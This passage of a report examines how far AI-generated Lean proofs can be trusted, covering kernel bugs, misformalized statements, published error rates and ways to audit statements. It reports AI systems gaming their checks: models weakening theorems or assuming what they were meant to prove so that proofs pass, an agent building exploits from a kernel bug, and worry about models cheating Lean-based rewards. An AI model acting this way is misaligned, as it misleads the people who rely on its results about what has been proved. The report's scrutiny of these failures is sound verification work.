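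The proof used an option that accepts the compiler's answers on trust, so the kernel was not at fault. The option adds an axiom, which `#print axioms` listed as a fourth entry beside the three standard ones. That entry would have been a warning to anyone who ran the command. The Lean team merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the disagreement within five days.

Arithmetic on very large numbers is another weak point. Lean uses a library called GMP for it, and bugs in GMP versions before 6.3.0 can make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. Some official Linux releases of Lean used GMP 6.1.2 until August 2026. Kernels that don't use GMP would catch the resulting errors.

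The table lists some of the faults that Lean's developers fixed that summer. The details come from the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

| Release with the fix | Fault | What would stop a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Kernel bug that hostile code could use from inside the same running program | Comparator |
| July 28 | The Collatz bug in the kernel | An up-to-date nanoda |
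| August 21 | Kernel answers that depended on the order of earlier questions | nanoda |
| August 21 | Kernel bug behind the false proof that nanoda also accepted | Probably lean4lean |
| August 21 | Memory error in the software that runs Lean's kernel | A kernel that doesn't use that software |
| September 14 | Conflict between a definition and its compiled code | The list of axioms |

No single check covers every row, and the list is incomplete. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) records another kernel bug that could get past Comparator unless a second kernel was running.

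### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026 Max von Hippel, who has worked with formal methods for about eight years, bet $256 against his co-author, who writes and reviews Lean code at the Mathlib Initiative. Von Hippel wins if, within a year, an AI-generated proof of an apparently significant result passes Comparator and then gets at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users before anyone finds a flaw. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement.

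Von Hippel argues that Lean's clear yes or no makes it an attractive source of rewards for companies training AI, and that models trained on such rewards often learn to cheat. He wonders whether some of the bugs OpenAI reported were first exposed by a model cheating in training, although according to Lean's release notes they were found through deliberate adversarial testing. He expects people to miss well-hidden tricks, because code can be very hard to read.

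His co-author agrees that more bugs exist and that AIs will exploit them, but expects the Lean community to notice quickly. Exploits tend to be fragile. The malformed definition in the Collatz proof, for example, produces an error when someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code. The commands that allow serious tampering are distinctive enough that a text search will often find them. The file that Comparator exports is inert data, so experts can safely examine it with as many tools as they like. He worries most about small tricks buried in enormous proofs, and concedes that he has thought less about errors in the trusted statement.

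The Collatz proof doesn't settle the bet. It appeared before the bet began, and von Hippel accepts that anyone who reviewed it could see that it was a cheat. The bet runs until September 2027. Even if von Hippel wins, that may not mean Lean's kernel is faulty, since a bad statement would also win him the bet.

Both positions assume that experts are examining the proof, but they disagree about whether two days are enough. A non-expert would therefore be sensible to wait a week or two before relying on a surprising result, although waiting doesn't help if no expert has examined the proof.

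### How much doubt belongs here

The Collatz bug and the three that OpenAI reported all needed deliberately constructed input, so someone writing ordinary Lean would not run into them by accident. This is less reassuring when the author is an AI, since AI systems helped find most of these bugs and an OpenAI agent turned one into two working exploits. Still, an exploit has to get past every kernel that people run, and it leaves traces in the file.

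A formal statement can be unfaithful because of an ordinary misunderstanding, with no exploit involved, as in Meta's textbook translations, and every kernel will accept it. So when a proof has passed a current version of Comparator with nanoda switched on, and outsiders have rebuilt it, far more of the remaining doubt is about the statement than about the machine check. When the only evidence is the author's word that the code compiles, the machine check is in serious doubt too. Rute observed that many AI-written proofs don't compile at all.

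Repeated rebuilding helps most when people use different checking software. If ten people run the same version of Lean's kernel, they can expose a missing file or a false report of success, but not a bug in that version, because they are all repeating the same calculation. Checking the proof with other kernels can expose such a bug, and so can checking it with later releases of Lean, which contain fixes for bugs that nobody knew about when the proof appeared. The Riemann hypothesis proof got this kind of attention within days, but most AI-written proofs don't. Computing time is rarely the obstacle. In the Arena's tests, Lean's kernel takes about 11 minutes to check the Navier–Stokes proof.

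## How formal statements go wrong, and how often

An error in a formal statement can mislead readers by making the statement easier to prove than the informal claim, as with the bank balances, so that a proof establishes too little. It can also mislead them by making the statement false, so that an AI can disprove it even if the informal claim is true.

### Default values

The 0 that Lean returns for 2 − 3 is a default value, and Mathlib gives default values to many other expressions that would otherwise be undefined. For example, 1/0 and the real square root of −1 are both 0 in Mathlib.

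A default value can hide the fact that the object under discussion doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number with a certain property, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. In their simplest case, the property amounts to not being the sum of two natural numbers. A shortened version of their Lean translation looks like this:

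```
noncomputable def n_e : Nat := sInf {n : Nat | ∀ x y : Nat, x + y ≠ n}
noncomputable def r_e : Rat := 1 / (n_e + 1)

theorem square : (r_e + 1) ^ 2 = r_e ^ 2 + 2 * r_e + 1 := by ring
```

Every natural number is the sum of itself and 0, so no number has the property and the textbook's n doesn't exist. `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Lean therefore takes n to be 0 and r to be 1, and accepts the theorem. The algebra is correct, but a reader who thinks the check covers the textbook's definition will wrongly believe that the textbook's n exists.

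Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, for more complicated properties, no algorithm can always tell whether such a number exists. This limits what an AI can do across all possible texts, but we can learn little from it about how often an AI mistranslates ordinary ones.

Default values can also make a true claim false. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI's translation of a textbook statement that any nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The textbook implicitly assumes that the matrices have inverses. Mathlib defines the "inverse" of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean version but lacks the identity. Three mathematicians rated the translation's faithfulness 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so even experts can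 miss this kind of error or disagree about whether it matters.

### Hypotheses that nothing satisfies

Most theorems say that if certain hypotheses hold, a conclusion follows. If nothing can satisfy the hypotheses, the theorem is true whatever its conclusion is:

```
theorem anything (n : Nat) (h1 : n < 3) (h2 : 5 < n) : 2 + 2 = 5 := by omega
```

Lean accepts the theorem "if a number is both below 3 and above 5, then 2 + 2 = 5" because no number meets both conditions. The theorem therefore applies to no number, and it doesn't show that 2 + 2 is 5.

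Real cases are harder to see. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one in an early version of CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite word that repeats with minimal period N, meaning N is the smallest number of places you can shift the word and get the same word back. The Lean version required that no number smaller than N be a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No word could meet the hypotheses, so a prover could "solve" a hard competition problem by deriving a contradiction from them. The formalizer should have written "no smaller positive number", and CombiBench has since corrected the statement.

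### Missing and added hypotheses

A formal statement with an extra hypothesis is weaker than the intended theorem because it covers fewer cases. When a hypothesis is missing, the statement covers more cases and is often false as a result, but a proof of it would also prove the intended theorem.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the Lean version of an exercise on linear maps as missing a hypothesis, because it doesn't require the vector space to be finite-dimensional. They say the result needs this condition, but it holds for every vector space if you accept the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean statement differs from the exercise, but proving it would establish more than the exercise requires.

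A missing hypothesis is more serious in a disproof, because it could let an AI "disprove" a conjecture that is true. In 1994, Rudolf Ahlswede and Levon Khachatrian disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, now listed as Problem 56, with a counterexample that has a parameter equal to 212. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, Alexeev describes trying to formalize that counterexample with Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic. Aristotle instead found a trivial counterexample with numbers like 2, because the conjecture as written lacked a hypothesis that mathematicians had taken for granted. This conjecture was false even with that hypothesis.

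For a proof, the main worry is added hypotheses, especially ones that assume the hard part. In *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026) report that when they gave Claude no explicit rules against this, it assumed inequalities it was supposed to prove, listing them as hypotheses.

Leaving out part of the conclusion also weakens a theorem. One problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad requires solvers to prove an inequality and determine when the two sides are equal. Several Lean versions include only the inequality.

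### Quantifiers in the wrong place

"For every" (∀) and "there is" (∃) are quantifiers, and their order matters:

```
∀ n : Nat, ∃ m : Nat, n < m    -- every number has a larger one: true
∃ m : Nat, ∀ n : Nat, n < m    -- one number is larger than all: false
```

Using the wrong quantifier can also make a theorem almost empty. Tekriwal and colleagues asked Claude to formalize a limit on the rounding error when a computer adds up a list of numbers. The limit should hold for every list, but in some attempts Claude stated only that it holds for at least one. That is much easier to prove, since adding up a list of zeros produces no rounding error.

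### The right name and the wrong definition

A concept in Mathlib may have the same name as one in a paper but a different definition. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes such a case in Google DeepMind's open collection of formal statements, also called Formal Conjectures. The case involves Erdős Problem 274. The problem is whether a group can be split into more than one coset (a shifted copy of a subgroup), all of different sizes, so that every element lies in exactly one coset.

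The first Lean version used Mathlib's `Partition`. When the pieces are subgroups, `Partition` only requires that combining their elements can produce every element of the group, not that every element belongs to a piece. For example, the numbers 0 to 5 form a group under addition that starts again from 0 after 5. Its subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} count as a `Partition` even though both contain 0 and neither contains 1 or 5, because 3 + 4 gives 1 and 3 + 2 gives 5. By Mathlib's definition, this is a split into pieces of different sizes, but it isn't what Erdős asked for.

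The latest models make this kind of mistake too. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 had to state a formula for the number of essentially different groups of a certain kind with n elements. Each group has its own multiplication, but Lean compared them all using its built-in multiplication for the numbers below n. As a result, the formal statement gave a count of 1 for every n, although there are two such groups with four elements.

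### A faithful copy of the wrong problem

Sometimes the Lean statement matches the source, but the source is wrong. The best-known example is Erdős Problem 124, which concerns which whole numbers are sums of distinct powers of certain fixed bases. Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li published a conjecture about this in 1996. Erdős then restated it with different hypotheses in two problem collections published in 1997, after his death.

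One night in November 2025, Alexeev gave Aristotle the Lean statement from Formal Conjectures, and by morning Aristotle had found a very short proof. The statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof didn't use it, so the proof answers the question as Erdős published it in 1997.

Nguyễn (2025) started a forum thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, in which Kevin Buzzard first responded that someone who knew the problem should confirm the statement before everyone got excited. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, then explained that Aristotle had solved the easier 1997 version. The 1996 version is harder, and the proof appears to have no bearing on it. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. He also doubted that anyone had seriously tried the easy version in the decades since,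 and said that he hadn't.

Comparing the Lean code with the 1997 text would not have revealed any of this. Finding it required people who knew the problem's history. The website has since changed the wording of Problem 124.

### The counts and who made them

The table gives the published counts closest to an error rate. Two of its sources are new to this report. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) presents AnnalsChallenge, a set of 50 theorems from a leading journal. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time.

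| Source | Statements | Who wrote the Lean | Who judged it | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browning and colleagues | Main theorems of research papers | Experts, by hand | AI, then the experts | 11 of 50 |
| *Formal Conjectures* | Random sample of the collection, without open problems | People, some with AI help | People and AI | At least 14 of 100 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Textbook statements | Aristotle | Three people | 6 of 53 |
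| Zhang and colleagues | Textbook statements | Agent using GPT-5.2 | AI, then people for those it rejected | At least 54 of 198 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Textbook statements | GPT-6 Astra | AI only | At least 1 of 214 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Textbook statements | Claude Opus 5.5 | AI only | At least 3 of 218 |
| *LeanSide* | Steps in students' proofs | AI | Experts | 40 of 1,155 |

The rows from Zhang and colleagues count only statements that compiled. Nobody had proved the journal theorems or the textbook statements in Lean when the judges looked at them, and only some of the Formal Conjectures sample had proofs. So none of the rows gives the share of unfaithful statements among those that an AI wrote and proved and a company then announced, which is what a reader of announcements would most like to know. That share may be higher, since statements that are too easy are more likely to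 get proved.

### Eleven mistakes in fifty

Mathematicians with Lean experience spent ten months writing the AnnalsChallenge statements by hand. They reviewed each one in depth and asked the papers' authors when the meaning was unclear. They then ran three rounds of AI audits and checked the findings themselves. The audits found nothing of mathematical significance for 32 papers, but for 11 they found that the team had made a mistake despite this care.

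The team sorted 207 papers by how hard their main theorems would be to state in Lean and began with the easiest. It formalized 36 of the 40 papers in the easiest class and none of the 74 in the two hardest, so the 50 statements aren't a random sample from some larger group. If they were, the 95% confidence interval for that group's error rate would run from about 13% to 35%.

The interval is therefore a reasonable guide only for statements that experts write by hand and review once, in areas that Mathlib covers well. Mistakes are probably more common in statements of theorems that need many new definitions. The interval doesn't apply to statements written by AI. It also doesn't apply to the published version of AnnalsChallenge, because the team fixed all 11 mistakes before release. By October 2, 2026, people had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems, and nobody had found another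 misformalization.

The count includes only mistakes that the AI audits caught, so the true number could be higher. Browning and colleagues also don't say how serious the 11 were.

For the remaining 7 papers, the audits found that the printed theorem was false because it lacked an assumption. Human reviewers had already caught slips in two others, so 9 of the 50 theorems were wrong as printed. Nearly all the slips were trivial. For example, one theorem fails when n is 2, and another needs a certain set to be nonempty. An expert reader makes such corrections without noticing, but a formalizer who copies the printed theorem exactly gets a false statement.

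### Why 511 fixes in 3,604 statements is not an error rate

Browning and colleagues also report that Formal Conjectures contained 3,604 statements on October 2, 2026, and had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations. The fixes count errors that were already found and corrected, so the ratio of the two numbers, 14%, is not the share of statements that are wrong.

People have already made the 511 repairs, so the count doesn't show how many of today's statements are wrong. A statement can need several repairs, as Problem 274 did, and one repair can cover several statements. The count also leaves out errors that nobody has found. If more people look for errors, the count goes up even as the collection gets better.

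The error rate also depends on what you count. *Formal Conjectures* reports 7,559 statements and 291 fixed misformalizations, a ratio of about 4%, but the total includes thousands of small tests and supporting lemmas.

The 291 cases are more useful for showing which errors are common. In 252 of them, or 87%, the informal problem was clear and the formalizer mistranslated it. Another 23 came from conventions that the source left unstated, and 16 from errors in the source itself. These shares cover only the errors that people found and fixed, and some kinds are easier to find than others.

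The random sample in the table does give an error rate of 14 unfaithful statements in 100, with a confidence interval of about 8% to 22%. Its match with the 14% from the misleading division is a coincidence. The estimate applies to an early frozen version of the collection. Half of the sampled statements were tests, supporting lemmas or textbook results, so the rate for research problems alone may be different.

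Of the 14, seven differed slightly from the source but were at least as hard to prove, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than the intended claim. This breakdown matters more to a reader than the total, because a proof of one of the three weaker statements could mislead people.

The defect counts for AI benchmarks need the same caution. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems and found 398 defects that a machine could confirm. Exactly half were unsafe axioms in a single collection of 325 problems. Many of the others came from overlapping copies of the same collections, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against reading the totals as error rates.

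### Statements written by AI

Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four university textbooks and asked AI systems to translate them without proving them. The result for Aristotle is the easiest to interpret, because three people independently reviewed a random sample of its translations. Of the 53 that compiled, a majority of reviewers judged 6 unfaithful, or 11% (confidence interval about 5% to 23%). Pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the sample, so a difference of a few points between two systems may not mean much.

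The agent built on GPT-5.2 did worse, with at least 27% of its compiling statements unfaithful, partly because it could revise its drafts in response to Lean's error messages. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and two AI judges accepted 45 of them as faithful. With Lean's error messages, it produced 203, and the judges accepted 127. The error messages therefore greatly increased the number of accepted statements, but they also raised the number that compiled and were rejected from 9 to 76. When the agent needed only one or two steps, the judges accepted 83% of its statements. When it needed 19 or more, they accepted about 12%.

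*LeanSide* reports a similar effect. Experts found the system unfaithful on 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but on 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%), where a check is most useful. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes didn't match. The AI corrected the mistake to get its code to compile, as GPT-6 Astra did with the cubic, although its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning.

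Newer models do much better on the textbook statements. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had no tools and one attempt each, and about 95% of their statements compiled. GPT-5.2, the judge, rejected 54 of these. Two other AI models reviewed the rejections and attributed only 4 to faulty translation. Most of the rest were the judge's errors.

This suggests error rates of about 1%, but the evidence is weaker than for Aristotle. No person checked these translations, and nobody reviewed the ones that GPT-5.2 accepted. One of the two reviewing models was Claude Opus 5.5 itself. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training. Their true error rates on this material are probably well below the older agent's 27%, but nobody has measured them.

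How often formal statements go wrong also depends on the area of mathematics. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests AI on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which a Gemini-based agent had translated into Lean. It argues that misformalization is relatively unlikely there because the statements use only whole numbers and simple operations. This is plausible, although simple operations such as subtraction have traps too. A low error rate for such statements wouldn't carry over to subjects with long chains of definitions, such as the manifolds in Meta's textbook translations.

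### Scientific computing

The case studies by Tekriwal and colleagues, published in November 2026, show where current agents need help when the subject is a calculation on a real computer. They cover only a handful of tasks, which the researchers chose themselves, and don't provide an error rate.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Astra, took about four minutes to state and prove that two descriptions of a calculation are equivalent, working from exact definitions and a complete written proof supplied by the researchers. On a harder task, it replaced a theorem about functions of several variables with the version for one variable. It stopped doing this only when the researchers reminded it that an honest gap was better than a dishonest theorem.

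Claude had the most trouble with the rounding-error theorem. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and can't store numbers above a certain size. The written proof assumed "no overflow", meaning that no result in the calculation exceeds that size. Claude instead used a model of arithmetic with no size limit. A theorem in that model applies to an idealized computer and doesn't show which calculations on a real one are safe.

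The same draft assumed one of the inequalities that Claude was supposed to prove, and never defined the method of addition that the theorem is about. The next draft let a key quantity in the error limit be any number, although the written proof gives a formula for it. The researchers supplied the method as pseudocode and kept correcting the statement until Claude got it right on the sixth attempt.

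## What can stand in for a human reading of the statement

Many announcements don't name anyone who has audited the formal statement. A non-expert can then try to read the statement or look for other evidence that it is faithful.

### Reading it yourself

Formal statements are often short, but an experiment suggests that reading one with a guide to the symbols is riskier than it looks. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 adults on signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "between times 5 and 20, always stay out of this zone". Participants saw a simple game of capture the flag and a set of rules for the blue team. They had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some such plans would lose, or whether no plan could obey the rules. They received instructions, practice questions with feedback, and a payment for each correct answer.

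On average, the participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could expect to score about 50%. The participants also leaned towards "valid", and were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed the blue team to lose. Wrongly answering "valid" is the dangerous mistake in a statement audit, because it means accepting a statement that guarantees less than it seems to.

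Thirteen participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Greater familiarity correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28), and scores within this group varied a lot. These participants were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues then reanalysed an earlier study of students and researchers who knew a similar logic. Those participants did better on an easier task, judging whether one sequence of events obeyed a rule, but some groups again had more trouble when the correct answer was no.

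The experiment didn't use Lean, and the experts may never have practised this kind of checking, so the 45% doesn't apply to a mathematician who reads Lean every day. It is still a good reason for non-experts not to rely on their own reading. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants found one winning plan and stopped looking. Anyone who does try to read a formal statement would do better to look for a way it could be true while the informal claim is false.

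### Five substitutes

These are the main substitutes for a human audit, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. An AI translates the formal statement back into English.
2. Somebody tests the statement on special cases, or derives known facts from it.
3. An AI audits the statement.
4. Two independent formalizations turn out to be equivalent.
5. The theorem matches a formal statement that people wrote and reviewed before anyone looked for the proof.

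The order of these checks is a judgement, and a lower-ranked check done carefully can be worth more than a higher-ranked one done carelessly. The checks also catch different errors, so a statement that has passed several is safer than one that has passed only the best.

### Translating the statement back into English

*EconCSLib* (2026) describes a Lean library for research in economics and computation. Its review page shows each statement from a paper beside the Lean version and an English version that an AI wrote from the Lean code. The AI isn't given the paper, so it can't repeat what the paper says. If the AI's English version differs from the paper's statement, someone should check the code.

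A non-expert can compare the two texts because both are in ordinary language. The comparison can easily reveal an added hypothesis or a missing half of the conclusion, but it works less well when a familiar symbol has an unfamiliar meaning. The payments company's useless theorem would probably be translated as "for any natural numbers, the balance minus the amount spent is at least zero", which is what the company hoped to read. Even a good translator would add that this subtraction stops at zero only if it identified that detail as important.

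It helps to translate the version in which Lean has filled in everything the code leaves implicit. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes reviewers who inspected that version in a second pass to look for unintended parameters or assumptions.

Bastounis and colleagues object that someone must still establish that the translation back is faithful, which is the original problem in reverse. They are right, which is why this evidence ranks last. The translation can still expose errors, because a mistake in the Lean code stays hidden only if the translation back hides it too. But English may not help readers much. When Siu and colleagues showed some of their rules in English, participants preferred the English but were no more accurate.

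### Special cases and consequences

A definition should give the right answers in cases where everyone knows the answer. The definition of `odd` from the start of this report can be tested like this:

```
example : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
example : ¬ odd 4 := fun ⟨k, hk⟩ => by omega
```

The lines state that 3 is odd and that 4 is not. If the definition had left out the `+ 1`, Lean would have rejected both.

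A program can generate some tests automatically. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (Clason, Helin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean library called AutoIP. Inverse problems involve recovering a cause from indirect and noisy measurements, as a medical scanner recovers an image. The researchers wrote the statements in ordinary mathematical language, and AI agents translated them into Lean and proved them. For each formal statement, a conventional program then generated two tasks: find a case where the hypotheses hold, and find one where they fail. AI agents had to complete all 503 tasks with proofs in Lean. A theorem about numbers that are both below 3 and above 5 would fail the first task, because no such numbers exist.

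The tests exposed a problem in a theorem from the standard literature. The theorem concerns methods for estimating an unknown solution from noisy data, and says that a method converges to the true solution if its error always stays within a certain limit:

```
error  ≤  c × δ^(ν/(ν+1)) × ρ^(1/(ν+1))    for every ρ > 0
```

Here δ is the noise level, c and ν are fixed positive numbers, and ρ limits the size of the true solution in a certain sense. A true solution of 0 is within the limit for every ρ, however small, and the right-hand side shrinks towards 0 as ρ does. The method must therefore return exactly 0 whenever the data are within δ of 0. Tikhonov regularization, a standard method, returns 0 only when the data are exactly 0, so it doesn't satisfy the hypothesis. The theorem is true but covers far fewer methods than it appears to. Clason's own lecture notes had applied it to methods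 that it doesn't cover.

This problem nearly went undetected because an agent first completed the task with a trivial example in which everything is zero, and nobody noticed. It became apparent only after the researchers required non-trivial examples, and this was the only theorem for which the agents still offered the zero operator.

Another error in AutoIP would have passed even the stricter test. One lemma compares two subspaces, U and V, and assumes that U is finite-dimensional and has a smaller dimension than V. The AI used Mathlib's `finrank`, which gives the dimension as a natural number and returns 0 if the dimension is infinite. When V is infinite-dimensional, the hypothesis therefore fails and the Lean version of the lemma doesn't apply. A search for an example that satisfies the hypothesis would still succeed, because many finite-dimensional ones do. Trying an infinite-dimensional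 V would have revealed the error, but someone would have had to think of trying one.

### AI audits

An AI audit can check a whole statement and find errors that no test was designed to catch. The audits of AnnalsChallenge caught 11 mistakes that experts had missed. But a report of an error is much more useful than a report that there are none. If an AI reports a missing hypothesis, a specialist can check that one point, but confirming that everything matches requires repeating the whole audit.

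AI agents have compared all of AutoIP's roughly 200 definitions and results with the originals, while the researchers have so far reviewed only some, including 25 of the 51 theorems stated in Lean. In an early round, Claude Opus 5 judged that 17 of 224 items did not match. The researchers then reorganized the library so that each item's formal statement had its own file. In three later rounds, each covering between 205 and 229 items, Claude Opus 5.5 found one mismatch in total.

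Clason and colleagues credit the reorganization for part of the improvement and think the newer model may also have helped. The result is encouraging, but Opus 5.5 had also written part of the Lean code, and Opus 5 had written the rest. A low error count from an auditor in the same model family could mean that few errors remain or that the auditor fails to detect them.

AI reviewers disagreed much more about the quality of the code. GPT-5.6 Sol raised about 300 objections, of which Claude Opus 5 accepted slightly over half. Opus 5 then reviewed the revised code in a new session and raised more than 450 objections to its own work. An agent review had also accepted an awkward first definition of the Moore–Penrose inverse, an operation that finds the smallest of the best approximate solutions to an equation. It returned a default value of 0 wherever the inverse doesn't exist, and it didn't present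 the inverse as a linear map, so each later use required proving the same facts again. Repairing the definition took AI agents several hours of computing.

These episodes are weak evidence that people can't simply delegate the review of statements to AI, though Clason and colleagues take them as a sign of this. The objections were about matters such as naming, generality and documentation, on which human programmers disagree too, and the first definition of the inverse was hard to use but not false. The episodes show that AI reviewers are unreliable judges of library design, which is a different skill from noticing that a formal statement differs in meaning from the original.

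AI auditors can miss the same errors, which is a reason for caution. Suppose two auditors each miss one unfaithful statement in ten. If their mistakes are independent, about one in a hundred will get past both. If they miss the same statements, it is still one in ten. Models of the same family share much of their training, so they are likely to resolve an ambiguous sentence in the same way or overlook the same default value. Running one model several times catches errors it misses by chance, but not those caused by a consistent misreading. A model from another developer is a better second auditor, although it will have been trained on many of the same public texts.

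An outsider should therefore ask which model wrote the statement, which models audited it, what they found, and how the hard cases were handled. A list of problems and repairs is more convincing than just "passed". *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes work towards formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. AI does much of the checking there, and people decide what to do when the source is ambiguous or a correction to it lacks clear support.

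### Does a theorem rule out reliable AI translation?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI can ever be fully reliable at this, and they support the claim with a theorem. The theorem builds on their textbook example, in which n is the smallest natural number with a certain property and may not exist. Here, p is a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and n has the property if the equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. With nine or more of these unknowns, no algorithm can tell for every such polynomial whether any n has the property.

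The proof turns a question about equations into a question about computer programs:

1. For any program, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. This is a known result, and nine unknowns are enough.
2. So "some n has the property" means the same as "there is an input on which the program runs forever".
3. No algorithm can decide that for every program. It would remain impossible even with a device that solved the halting problem, the famous unsolvable problem of telling whether a program stops on one given input.

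Bastounis and colleagues hold that if n doesn't exist, the text has no faithful translation and the AI must refuse to give one. An AI that always either translated faithfully or correctly refused would have to decide whether n exists, which is impossible. They make the problem as hard as they like by using more complicated properties, and conclude that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

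The mathematics is sound, but it rules out only an AI that is right about every possible text. An AI could be right about every text anyone has written without contradicting the theorem. The argument also depends on the rule about refusing. A translator could instead write "such an n exists" as an explicit claim for someone to prove, leaving open whether it is true. Translators do this all the time with conjectures, since stating a conjecture in Lean doesn't require knowing whether it is true.

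The theorem is about algorithms, and Bastounis and colleagues don't show that human auditors can do any better. A mathematician with one of these polynomials also has no general method for finding out whether n exists.

An AI can read the original statement and the formal one and give an opinion on whether they match, as a human reader would. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that machines can't judge faithfulness because formal proof can't settle it, but neither the AI nor the human is producing a formal proof when giving an opinion. Whether the AI's opinion deserves trust depends on how accurate its past judgments have been.

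### Independent formalizations that agree

If two groups formalize a claim independently and then prove the versions equivalent, an error will usually go unnoticed only if it occurs in both. Suppose one AI had stated the payments company's claim with `Nat` and another with `Int`. The `Nat` version is true and the `Int` version is false, so no valid proof could show them equivalent, and the company would have known that something was wrong.

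In logic, any two true statements are equivalent, so if someone proved the Riemann hypothesis, they could then prove in one line that it is equivalent to "3 is odd". A proof of equivalence is therefore informative only if it doesn't use the proofs of the theorems themselves, or if it shows that two definitions agree on every input.

The Moore–Penrose inverse is a good example of definitions that agree. Tau Ceti, a fast-growing Lean library that AI agents review, defines it for finite-dimensional spaces, and AutoIP defines it for infinite-dimensional ones in a different way. For an operation T, at most one operation B satisfies these four equations, in which the star stands for the adjoint, a generalization of swapping a matrix's rows and columns:

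```
TBT = T     BTB = B     (TB)* = TB     (BT)* = BT
```

Clason and colleagues point out that AutoIP's inverse satisfies all four standard equations whenever it is defined everywhere, so the two definitions coincide wherever both apply. A specialist can check these equations instead of studying either definition.

Independent versions can still share an error from their source. Two perfect translations of Erdős Problem 124 as printed in 1997 would agree, and both would state the easier problem. If the same AI wrote both versions, they may also share errors it tends to make.

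### A statement that people fixed first

An AI that writes both the statement and the proof can weaken the statement until a proof works, as Claude did when it assumed inequalities that it was supposed to prove. Freezing the statement before the proof is written prevents this, and Comparator can confirm that the finished proof proves that statement. On lean-eval, for example, new problems are reviewed before they join the benchmark, and people submit solutions only afterwards. Clason and colleagues describe a similar workflow that the mathematician Scott Armstrong developed for research papers. A paper's author approves a small set of key statements, which are then frozen. If one turns out to be wrong, a new version needs new approval.

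AutoIP's researchers reviewed the statements after the agents had proved them. They avoided reading statements that the agents later discarded, but reviewing late also let bad design choices spread.

Freezing a statement doesn't make it faithful, as the payments company's `Nat` version shows. So it also matters who reviewed the statement, and whether the reviewer or the author had any interest in making it easy to prove.

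### The Riemann hypothesis

No person has read all 17 million lines of Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the statement in Mathlib that it proves is short. In essence it reads:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. This is the hypothesis as mathematicians state it, since they also exclude the zeros at the negative even integers. The formal statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but Mathlib has to assign it a value.

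The line depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which is longer but has its own supporting evidence. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the formal statement and much of the theory around it. The project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about prime numbers that follows from the behaviour of related functions. Proofs like these would probably have failed if the definition were badly wrong.

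Their paper appeared in July 2025, 16 months before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit Claude's proof. The two comparison tools showed that the theorem's statement is identical to Mathlib's definition. This is better than showing that they are equivalent, because any two true statements are logically equivalent, even if they mean different things.

The machine check was also unusually thorough. unwire.hk reports that dozens of people rebuilt the proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log showing that all 175,187 files compiled and passed a recheck by Lean's kernel. Two of the other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint (2026). *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that some extra checks were still running on November 22, a day after the Lean and Mathlib communities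 certified the result. One was a second kernel check, this time of the whole proof exported as plain data. Several independent programs had already accepted that export, so the communities' confidence was reasonable.

Sutherland also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). This is a demanding test of the formal statement's consequences, because a statement that was too weak would not imply these equivalents.

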